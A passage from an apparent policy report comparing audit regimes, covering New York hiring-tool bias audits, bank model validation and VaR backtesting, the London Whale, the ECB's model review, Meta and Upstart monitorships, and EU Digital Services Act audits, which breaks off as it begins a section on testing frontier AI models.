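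Auditors can fairly reply that the law requires only these statistics. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, note that the impact analysis is its only explicit requirement. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino criticise the impact ratio but understand why the city chose it, since an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to auditors or employers breaking the rules.

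The reply is less convincing when auditors claim more than the statistics support. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The department describes its requirements as a minimum, so auditors can do more. Lam and colleagues also check whether differences are statistically significant, whether the company has assessed the risk of bias, and whether someone there is responsible for that risk and has influence over changes to the product. Clients would presumably have to pay for the extra work, and an employer that only wants to comply can choose a cheaper audit.

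### Whether audits have changed any tools

An audit could still be worthwhile if a poor result led the vendor to repair its tool. Little public evidence shows whether this happens. Gerchick and colleagues do not document a case. Neither do Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who say their software can help clients reduce errors and bias but give no before-and-after results for any tool. Such repairs may have gone unreported, since a vendor has no duty to announce one or explain what prompted it.

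Comparing successive audits should help, but the published reports make this difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 reports they identified from 2023. Nearly all of those had the same auditor and type of data. Some appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 report, while others used newer data or a mixture. The reports did not give version numbers or other details that would show whether the tool had changed substantially. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have improved the tool, or a different set of people might have applied.

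A more convincing test would be to run the old and new versions of a tool on the same applications and compare the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that reports should at least explain who reviewed the results and how the employer decides what to change in response.

There is clearer evidence that some employers avoid such tools, either altogether or only for New York jobs, as Columbia News Service and Wright and colleagues reported. This may protect applicants from a biased tool, but it leaves the tool unchanged, and other employers may keep using it.

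The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that the law had failed to create a strong system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer. The small number of published audits supports its conclusion about auditing. But the institute relied on interviews, and measuring whether hiring became fairer would require data on who got jobs before and after the law.

There is little evidence on more recent audits. Gerchick and colleagues' collection ends in November 2024. Timko and Schmidt describe a later review in which the State Comptroller's staff counted potential violations, but that count does not show whether the tools had become less biased. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems by running them together with the developers and auditors. If the city did this and repeated it on the same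 tools a year later, it could also find out whether any had improved.

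## Validating a bank's model

Banks can compare their models' predictions with what happened. A trading desk can do this every evening, when it learns how much it made or lost. For 15 years, US regulators have also encouraged banks to validate each model before using it and to keep testing it afterwards.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, treat validation as an internal process in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Validation is therefore usually not a third-party audit, though a bank may hire outside firms to help. Internal auditors check whether the validators are doing their job, and government supervisors can examine the whole arrangement.

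### What validators check

The 2011 guidance, usually known as SR 11-7, calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by objective, well-informed people who can get a model changed. Validators should have no stake in the outcome, and the bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They need technical skill, knowledge of the business that uses the model, explicit authority, and support from senior managers. The agencies suggested judging a validator's influence by how often the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation.

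Validators of a model that predicts loan defaults would start by asking why the developers chose its method and variables, whether the borrowers in its data resemble the bank's current ones, and whether a small change in a borrower's income causes an implausibly large change in the prediction.

Once the bank starts using the model, validators monitor it. They check that the incoming data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also compare the model's predictions with those of another model and study cases where staff overrule it. If loan officers often reject the model's recommendations and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs rebuilding. An employer could similarly track when recruiters overrule a hiring tool.

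The validators also compare predictions with outcomes, which is called backtesting when the outcomes come from a period the developers did not use to build the model. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, the validators need to find out whether the model is wrong or the difference is due to chance.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. A vendor may refuse to reveal its code, so the bank may have to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. It should then check the model's performance against its own outcomes. This is stricter than Local Law 144, under which an employer can rely on pooled data that include very few of its own applicants.

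### The 2026 replacement

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third agency replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is shorter and relaxes several of the earlier expectations.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for every model | Depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes |
| Serious deficiencies | The bank should bar or tightly restrict use until it fixes them, and reject the model if it cannot | The bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model |
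| Use before validation | If validation is not feasible, or under a temporary exception | In certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| List of all models | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is common industry practice |
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to error | Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet does not count as a model |

The new text is not enforceable in itself, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). The agencies call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance still covers other AI, such as machine-learning credit scores. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

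One reasonable argument for more flexibility is that a yearly review of every minor model takes time that validators could spend on the few that could seriously harm the bank. The agencies also say that the rigour of a validation matters more than where the validators sit in the organisation. But a validator who wants to stop a profitable model has lost a useful argument, because the new text no longer says that a bank should bar a seriously deficient model.

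### Backtesting a trading model

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, its model predicts that the bank will lose more than $10 million on 1% of trading days. A day with a larger loss is an "exception", and the share of days that are not exceptions is the model's coverage.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, tests these models by counting exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model should produce 2.5 on average, but the number varies by chance. If exceptions occur independently and each day has probability q of producing one, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

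C(250, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, q is 1%. If the model's true coverage is only 98%, q is 2%, and the bank has twice as many bad days as it claims.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* divides the results into three zones. The probabilities below come from its figures.

| Zone | Exceptions | Accurate model (99%) | True coverage 98% | True coverage 95% |
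|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| Yellow (now called amber) | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage therefore stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. If leaving the green zone counts as an alarm, the test detects this defect 56% of the time and gives a false alarm for 11% of accurate models. If 20% of banks' models have 98% coverage and the rest are accurate, a green result lowers the chance that a model is defective from 20% to about 11%.

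A stricter threshold of three exceptions would miss only 12% of models with 98% coverage, but it would also flag 46% of accurate ones. The Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark and made the bank's capital requirement rise with the number of exceptions. The requirement includes a multiplier of 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten or more. In the yellow zone, supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model before they act.

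More data would help more than a different threshold. With 1,000 days and an alarm at 15 exceptions, the test would miss about 10% of models with 98% coverage and flag about 8% of accurate ones. But collecting 1,000 trading days of data takes four years, and the bank may change its portfolio or replace the model in that time.

The count also doesn't reflect the size or timing of losses. A loss counts as one exception whether it exceeds the VaR estimate by $1 million or $1 billion. Five exceptions in a single week count the same as five spread over the year, although a cluster might mean that the model fails in a crisis. SR 11-7 recommended checking for clusters separately.

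Even the daily profit or loss needs careful definition. Steady fee income can hide trading losses that the model failed to predict, while trades made during the day can cause an exception that the model was not designed to cover. The Committee requires banks to count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions, and the larger count determines the zone.

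### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 are a well-documented case in which a bank approved a defective model. Traders in the London branch of its Chief Investment Office, including one nicknamed the "London Whale", had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can pay their debts.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the events in its 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit. Late that month the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach and allowed the traders to take more risk. In May the bank returned to the old model.

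An internal review group at the bank had noticed one of the new model's weaknesses. The office calculated its VaR on spreadsheets, a process the group found "error prone", according to the finance magazine CFO's account of the bank's own report. The bank approved the model anyway and never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation.

The reviewers missed an error in one of the model's formulas. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) says the error lowered the VaR. According to the bank's report, the spreadsheet divided the change between an old rate and a new one by the sum of the two rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 10 to 12, the change is 2. Dividing by the average, 11, gives 18%, while dividing by the sum, 22, gives 9%. The error therefore made rates look half as volatile as they were, though the bank could not say exactly how much it lowered the total VaR.

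The sudden halving of the VaR should have prompted a closer look, but the office had expected a large fall because it thought the old model overstated its risk. The bank's report also found that the reviewers had required only limited backtesting. SR 11-7, then nine months old, had warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them.

The bank's report also found that the office had pushed for quick approval of the model. The report cited some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result, and said this may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions.

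By the end of 2012 the office had lost more than $6 billion. The traders' positions caused the losses, and nobody can say how much a correct VaR would have reduced them. The bank still earned $21.3 billion that year, so the losses did not threaten its survival. The validators had recognised that the spreadsheets were unreliable but still let the office use them, so better detection alone might not have prevented the failure.

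The supervisors did not make up for this. *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had correctly identified risks in the office's trading. The New York Fed planned examinations of the office in 2008 and 2010, and another Federal Reserve team recommended a full one in 2009, but the New York Fed carried out none of them. It was short of staff, had other priorities, had weak controls over its planning, and lost much of its knowledge of the office in a 2011 reorganisation. It also failed to discuss the risks with the OCC, the main supervisor of JPMorgan's national bank.

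The inspector general could not say whether the examinations would have uncovered the weaknesses that led to the losses. The examinations could not have caught the spreadsheet error, because the bank adopted the new model later. They might have found that the office's risk managers were too weak to challenge its traders, since the 2010 examination was to cover governance and risk management.

### The European Central Bank's review

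In 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began a large programme of inspections to review the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. It worked with national authorities to check that the models followed the rules and produced reliable, comparable results, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB project report on TRIM* (2021). Banks already had approval to use these models, as the consultancy Zanders notes in *Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)*.

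Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings, about 25 per investigation (ECB, 2021). The ECB estimated that around a third of the findings had a material effect on a bank's capital requirements, governance or control of risk.

Capital requirements depend on risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 40% counts as €40 million. The review raised risk-weighted assets for the models investigated by 12%, or about €275 billion, because the banks had underestimated their risks, according to the ECB. At the basic international minimum of 8%, that increase requires about €22 billion of extra capital. GlobalCapital's *ECB* (2021) put the expected fall in core capital ratios at 0.71 percentage points.

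The ECB can impose binding requirements, and it gave banks deadlines for correcting the deficiencies. It also allowed them to keep using their models, sometimes with conditions. Many of the findings were therefore probably serious enough to require fixing a model but not withdrawing it.

### Why approved models had so many defects

Some of the findings may reflect a change in standards. Before the ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in 2014, national authorities approved their models, and each interpreted the rules in its own way. The review aimed to make these practices more uniform. A model could therefore have met a national supervisor's interpretation of a rule but not the ECB's. GlobalCapital also noted that the review might bring forward part of the effect of later international capital rules.

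The investigations were also unusually thorough. Teams went to the banks and examined the models broadly and in depth, so they would probably find more than someone who read a bank's documents when it applied for approval. Some defects may also have developed after approval, because models become outdated when a bank changes how it lends or the economy changes.

The shortage of outcome data probably allowed other defects to last. Banks' credit models estimate "loss given default", the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower stops paying. In almost all its investigations of credit models, the ECB found weaknesses with a high or very high impact in these estimates. A bank can count defaults after a year, but it may need several more years to sell the borrower's property and find out how much it has lost. If few borrowers default, the bank has little data to check its estimates against.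 But the shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the ECB also found serious deficiencies in VaR methods, which banks can test every day.

The direction of the errors suggests that incentives also played a part. If banks made mistakes at random, correcting them should have lowered capital requirements about as often as it raised them. But a bank has more reason to look for errors that make it hold too much capital than for errors that save it money, so over time the errors that remain will tend to favour the bank. However, supervisors look harder for underestimated risk, so some of the 12% may reflect their priorities.

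The published totals show that approval by an authority with legal powers is weak evidence that a model still meets the rules years later. The review is also a good reason to occasionally send a new team to re-examine approved systems in depth, even if routine checks have found nothing. The totals do not show how much each explanation contributed. They also do not give a detection rate for the earlier approvals, because some defects may be new and the ECB may have missed others.

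### What carries over to AI

A standing inventory would be useful for almost any AI audit. Under SR 11-7, a bank's inventory should cover models in use, in development and recently retired. It should list each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, who is responsible for it and when validators last checked it. If New York employers had to keep such a list of hiring tools, an inspector could use it to choose which claims of exemption to investigate. A frontier developer's list could include unreleased models that it uses internally. Because a company might leave something out, someone independent would also have to check that the list was complete. Under SR 11-7, this is the job of a bank's internal auditors.

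AI oversight could also borrow the power to block a model. A bias auditor in New York can report a very poor impact ratio but cannot stop the employer from using the tool. SR 11-7 said that a bank's risk-control staff should be able to restrict a model until developers fix its defects. An AI company could give its own safety staff that power, or a law could give it to a regulator that acts on an auditor's report. The London Whale suggests that formal authority is not enough if the people who want the model can pressure its reviewers. Bank examiners, who have served as a pattern for outside evaluators working inside AI developers, do not work for the bank, but the New York Fed's cancelled examinations show that they can fail for other reasons.

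Outcome data are available for some AI systems. A company that uses AI to detect fraud can compare the system's warnings with the frauds it later confirms. It can also run a new version alongside the old one and compare both with the same outcomes, as SR 11-7 recommended for adjusted models. A frontier developer could predict how often users will get past its safeguards in the next month, then have an auditor count the cases in a random sample of that month's conversations. A badly wrong prediction would be a reason to trust the developer's other estimates less.

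The harms that worry people most about frontier models do not produce frequent, measurable outcomes against which to check a forecast. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year when the true chance is 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely at the estimated rate and 60% likely at the true one, so a decade without one would barely help show which rate was right. A VaR model with the same error, which predicts exceptions on 1% of days when they occur on 5%, has a 99.5% chance of leaving the green zone within a year.

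SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures for models whose forecasts take years to test, but said these could not replace a full backtest. AI developers often replace a model within months, so an auditor may still be collecting outcomes for one version when most users have moved to the next.

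## Checking a platform's compliance with an order or a law

An auditor can check whether a company is obeying an order or a law by examining the company's controls (its rules and procedures) or by measuring a result and comparing it with a target. Meta, which owns Facebook, has undergone both kinds of check in the United States.

### Facebook's privacy controls

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years. Facebook used the accounting firm PwC. The campaign group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 assessment through a freedom-of-information request.

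That assessment covered the two years to 11 February 2017. PwC concluded that Facebook's controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information, according to Firstpost's *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC*. But Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected the data of 87 million Facebook users. EPIC dates the collection from 2014 to 2016, and Facebook had known about the collection since 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. The previous assessment, due in 2015, should have covered the part of the collection that took place before PwC's two-year period began.

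PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme that Facebook's managers had described in a written assertion. This method can show that a company follows its own procedures without showing that the procedures protect anyone. If a company's only control on outside app developers were a signed promise not to sell users' data, an assessor could confirm that every developer had signed, and the company would pass even if one of them had sold all the data. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the Cambridge Analytica transfer or whether PwC asked.

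PwC's next assessment, for 2017 to 2019, was more critical. It found that Facebook had mismanaged its employees' privacy training and had not properly vetted new products and features, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the scandal was public and the FTC had reopened its investigation, so PwC had a strong reason to look harder, but finding problems that late added little protection.

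The FTC's 2019 order now requires the assessor to gather facts and test samples independently, and forbids relying primarily on what managers assert. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who also reports every quarter to a privacy committee of the company's board. Lexology's *Facebook's new FTC independent assessor revealed* reports that Facebook then hired a new assessor. These changes address the main weakness in PwC's 2017 opinion, but the assessor still has no numerical target against which to judge the privacy programme.

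### Meta's housing advertisements

A separate case did produce numerical targets. The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing who saw housing ads. For example, an advertiser might make an ad available to equal numbers of men and women, but the algorithm might show it mostly to men. In a June 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta also had to build a system to reduce such differences, and the two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023.

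The settlement uses the word "variance" for the difference between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who saw it. If 50% of the eligible audience are women but women receive only 42% of the ad's impressions (the times it appears on someone's screen), 8% of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match. The variance is 8%. When there are more than two groups and a move between any two of them counts the same, the formula is

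variance = ½ × Σ |aᵢ − eᵢ|

where eᵢ is group i's share of the eligible audience and aᵢ is its share of the actual audience. Meta calculates this separately for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity.

The targets set the share of ads that must have a variance of no more than 10%, and the share that must have no more than 5%. With the Justice Department's consent, the consulting firm Guidehouse serves as the outside reviewer. For one September-to-December period, its results for race and ethnicity were as follows:

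| Variance | Apparent target | Meta's figure | Reviewer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 80.1% of ads | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 5% or less | 56.8% of ads | 58.8% | 58.8% |

Meta therefore met both targets by a small margin, and almost a fifth of the ads still had a variance above 10%. Guidehouse also verified that Meta met its targets for sex and for race or ethnicity in the first period, from January to April 2023, and again from May to August 2024. The targets apply to ads with at least 300 impressions.

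This check is much harder to pass with paperwork than PwC's was, because Meta has to produce a result. But Guidehouse, the reviewer, repeated the calculation on a dataset that Meta supplied, which is why the two sets of figures match exactly. Guidehouse could not get more detailed data for the period, so it supplemented its analysis with a synthetic dataset representing ten days of ads. Because it relied on Meta's data, it could detect an error in Meta's arithmetic more easily than an error in Meta's records. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges took their own pollution readings.

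A low variance doesn't mean that more people saw housing ads. Meta could reduce the variance by showing an ad to more women or to fewer men. Because Meta estimates users' race, mistakes in those estimates could also make the reported variance too high or too low.

### Upstart's lending model

The reviewer of Meta's ads checks one agreed number. Upstart, an online lender that uses AI to decide which loan applicants to approve, had a monitor with more freedom, which could choose its own tests and look for a better model. Upstart agreed to the monitoring in December 2020 with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, without a court or regulator ordering it.

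The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The firm was to review what data Upstart held, consult the parties and then select suitable tests. It had to determine whether the model disadvantaged any legally protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict repayment equally well. Two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS, worked with Relman Colfax.

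In its second report, in November 2021, the monitor, Relman Colfax, found that Upstart approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor had not adjusted for differences in creditworthiness, so the gap alone did not prove a legal violation. Under its method, the gap still required a search for alternatives, whereas a New York bias audit would have only reported the impact ratio.

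The monitor found no pricing disparities and no quantitative evidence that any of the model's variables acted as a close proxy for a protected characteristic such as race, so removing one suspicious variable would probably not have closed the gap. Building a different model looked more promising, and in September 2022 the monitor described one that would probably have been viable and caused smaller disparities for Black applicants. But Relman Colfax explains that Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to its current and future models.

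Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), but the company rejected the proposed alternative model. US law on lending discrimination requires a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative if it reasonably meets the lender's legitimate business needs. Relman Colfax wrote in its final report that the parties could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative performs well enough.

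The monitor wanted to allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform. In a hypothetical example, the current model ranks a pair of borrowers correctly 70% of the time, and a fairer model 69.5% of the time. If either figure could easily change by a percentage point with a new group of borrowers, the difference may be meaningless, and the monitor would lean towards treating the models as comparable. A lender that counts every measured loss of accuracy would reject the fairer model.

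Upstart said that approval disparities were an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may explain the gap, but it does not answer the monitor's question of whether another model would narrow it with little downside. Because the monitorship was voluntary, nobody had the power to settle the dispute, and the parties were still at an impasse when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

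### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a much broader check. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with dozens of duties, from publishing clear terms of service to reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, and the act limits how long an auditor can keep the same client, as Zornetta explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026).

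For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend how to comply. In practice, auditors have often given no conclusion. The platform publishes the audit with a report on what it has done in response.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). X, formerly Twitter, chose FTI Consulting.

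KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) contains the most complete count of the results, although KPMG has an interest in how people see these audits.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
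| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

There were 16 negative audits in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 in 2024, apparently because it includes every audit with at least one negative opinion. The 2025 round also had one fully positive audit, of the pornography site Stripchat, and one positive audit with comments, of Snapchat. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025.

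Failing a single duty is normally enough to cause a negative overall result, so such a result is less alarming than it sounds. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have a 95% chance of a negative result. The opinions on individual duties are more informative.

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptly telling people what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |
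| Suspending people who keep filing baseless reports | 15% | 25% |
| Promptly telling users the outcome of a complaint | 15% | 24% |
| Publishing figures on disputes and suspensions | 36% | 24% |
| Publishing a full report on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Explaining recommender systems and offering one without profiling | 13–25% | 0% |

Auditors found most failures where they could check a platform's conduct against a record, such as how long it took to reply to a user's report. They also found that some published figures did not match the platform's internal data. Zornetta, who studied all 19 audits from the 2024 round, concludes that legally requiring platforms to publish information does not make it reliable unless somebody verifies it.

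It is less clear that compliance improved between the rounds. The percentages for single duties add up to 100%, with no category for duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor fails a platform on a duty one year and declines to judge that duty the next, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has changed nothing. This appears to have happened at X, as described below. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* also compared audits of eight platforms on one narrow duty, letting users label paid content, and found that the auditors documented compliance in significantly different ways.

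### Recommender systems and risk assessments

The fall to zero in negative opinions on recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, is the clearest apparent success, though the two duties concerned are modest. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and let users change them where it offers a choice, and it must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. A platform could meet both duties and still have a feed that harms its users.

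Even these duties can be harder to judge than the opinions suggest. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember a user's choice of a feed without profiling. Holznagel found no mention of this problem in EY's audits. He attributes the omission to EY not working out what an effective choice would require.

Harmful recommendations fall mainly under the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Auditors reached a mixed set of opinions on these in 2025:

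| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how design, including recommender systems, affects them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

By contrast, 87% of opinions were positive on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, which is easy to check.

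In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 audits from the 2024 round and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A platform must also assess its risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch should have triggered an assessment.

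EY's audit of YouTube shows how little such a check may reveal about an algorithm. EY inspected the recommender system's documentation and code and confirmed that the main factors matched YouTube's public description. But it expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms because, it said, algorithms may not always work as intended and can introduce bias. As Holznagel argues, those are reasons to test an algorithm. The EU's rules for these audits require such tests only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts", but allow an auditor to test more.

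Outsiders who examined the substance of the risk assessments were more critical than most auditors. According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law analysed three years of the assessments and found five major gaps. It doubted that the assessments could provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form.

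### Where the auditors declined to judge

An auditor's opinion is most useful when a regulator later investigates the same duty, because the two conclusions can then be compared. But auditors have made this comparison difficult. The European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors to give no conclusion in many cases where the European Commission is already investigating the duty.

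EY followed this advice on 14 of Facebook's duties in the 2024 round, and KPMG followed it on six of TikTok's. EY explained that the Commission might have significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in the act that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason, and he notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully.

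Auditors could give an opinion on a duty under investigation based on their own evidence and warn readers that the investigation was under way. They are right that they cannot rule out evidence they have not seen, but that is true of every duty they audit. FTI gave conclusions on duties under investigation at X, and it was the only auditor in the 2024 round to issue a negative opinion on systemic risks. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender system, content moderation and advertising. X also claimed to have assessed its data-related risks separately but could not produce the assessment.

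X refused to carry out these recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X's 2025 audit contains no negative opinion on any individual duty, although its overall result was negative because of the number of investigations. The change of auditor removed the most critical opinions from the latest public audit without any evidence that X had fixed the problems, though the act allows such a change and FTI may have been too strict.

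The Commission has since reached several conclusions that can be set beside the audits:

| Platform and subject | What the auditor had published | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | BDO gave no conclusion in 2025 | Fined X €120 million in December 2025 |
| X, systemic risks | FTI gave negative opinions in 2024; BDO gave no conclusion in 2025 | Was still investigating in December 2025 |
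| AliExpress, unsafe and counterfeit goods | KPMG gave no conclusion on systemic risks in 2024 | Fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 |
| Temu, similar breaches | No audit published by December 2025 | Fined Temu €200 million in 2026 |
| TikTok, harmful recommendations | KPMG gave no conclusion on systemic risks in 2024 | Issued a preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026 |

X was fined partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reports that the AliExpress fine covered conduct up to at least June 2025. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect the company's improvements.

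The Commission accuses TikTok of letting its "For You" feed draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), the Commission found that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but had failed to analyse them properly or set adequate safeguards. TikTok can still contest the findings. If the Commission is right, an auditor who checked only that TikTok had listed its risks and recorded some countermeasures could have passed the company.

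No auditor in these cases gave a positive opinion on a duty that the Commission later found the platform had breached. This is weak evidence that the audits are accurate, because the Commission normally opens an investigation before it finds a breach, and an auditor who declines to judge any duty under investigation will rarely give an opinion that the Commission can contradict. Declining to judge these duties also means that the audits provide the least information where the regulator has the most serious concerns.

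### Disputes over vague criteria

Auditors say the duties on systemic risk are too vague. In its analysis, KPMG describes them as broad and open to subjective interpretation, and asks for further guidance. An auditor of company accounts can apply detailed standards developed over decades, but nobody has settled how much a platform must do to protect elections or public health.

EY dealt with the problem by leaving interpretation to its client, Meta. Its contract said it would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and its audit report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient, but he found no case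 in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

If the client sets the threshold, the audit shows only whether the client meets its own standard. Publishing its definitions is still useful, because regulators and researchers can now challenge them. Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the act themselves and accept that they will sometimes disagree, as courts do. FTI did a little of this interpreting in its audit of X when it used readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were clear.

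The auditors' complaint is strongest for risks that nobody knows how to measure. It is unconvincing for duties such as replying promptly, where an auditor could propose a deadline and explain it. More detailed guidance would probably help in both cases, and the Commission has begun to provide some. In its July 2025 guidelines on protecting children, it says that asking users to state their own age is not enough and that high-risk content requires age verification.

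### The 2026 round

Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most platforms compared their child-protection measures with those guidelines in the risk assessments they published in late 2026. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and gave it a negative opinion on protecting children for the second year in a row. This suggests that an auditor can judge whether a platform has met a contested duty when it is willing to, but a negative opinion does not force the platform to change.

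Not all of the 2026 documents were public by 1 December, so it is too early to compare the number of negative opinions with that of earlier years. Generative AI now appears throughout the risk assessments. X acknowledged that AI makes it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but mostly treated the risk as coming from content made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced such images. An auditor following the accounting firms' advice would therefore give no conclusion on whether X had assessed that risk properly.

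In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore have to pay for a yearly audit of ChatGPT's compliance with the Digital Services Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the auditor follows the approach EY took with YouTube, it will give no opinion on the model's design.

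## Testing a frontier model before release

Outside evaluators directly test some frontier models before release. They do so under voluntary agreements, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

### The usual procedure

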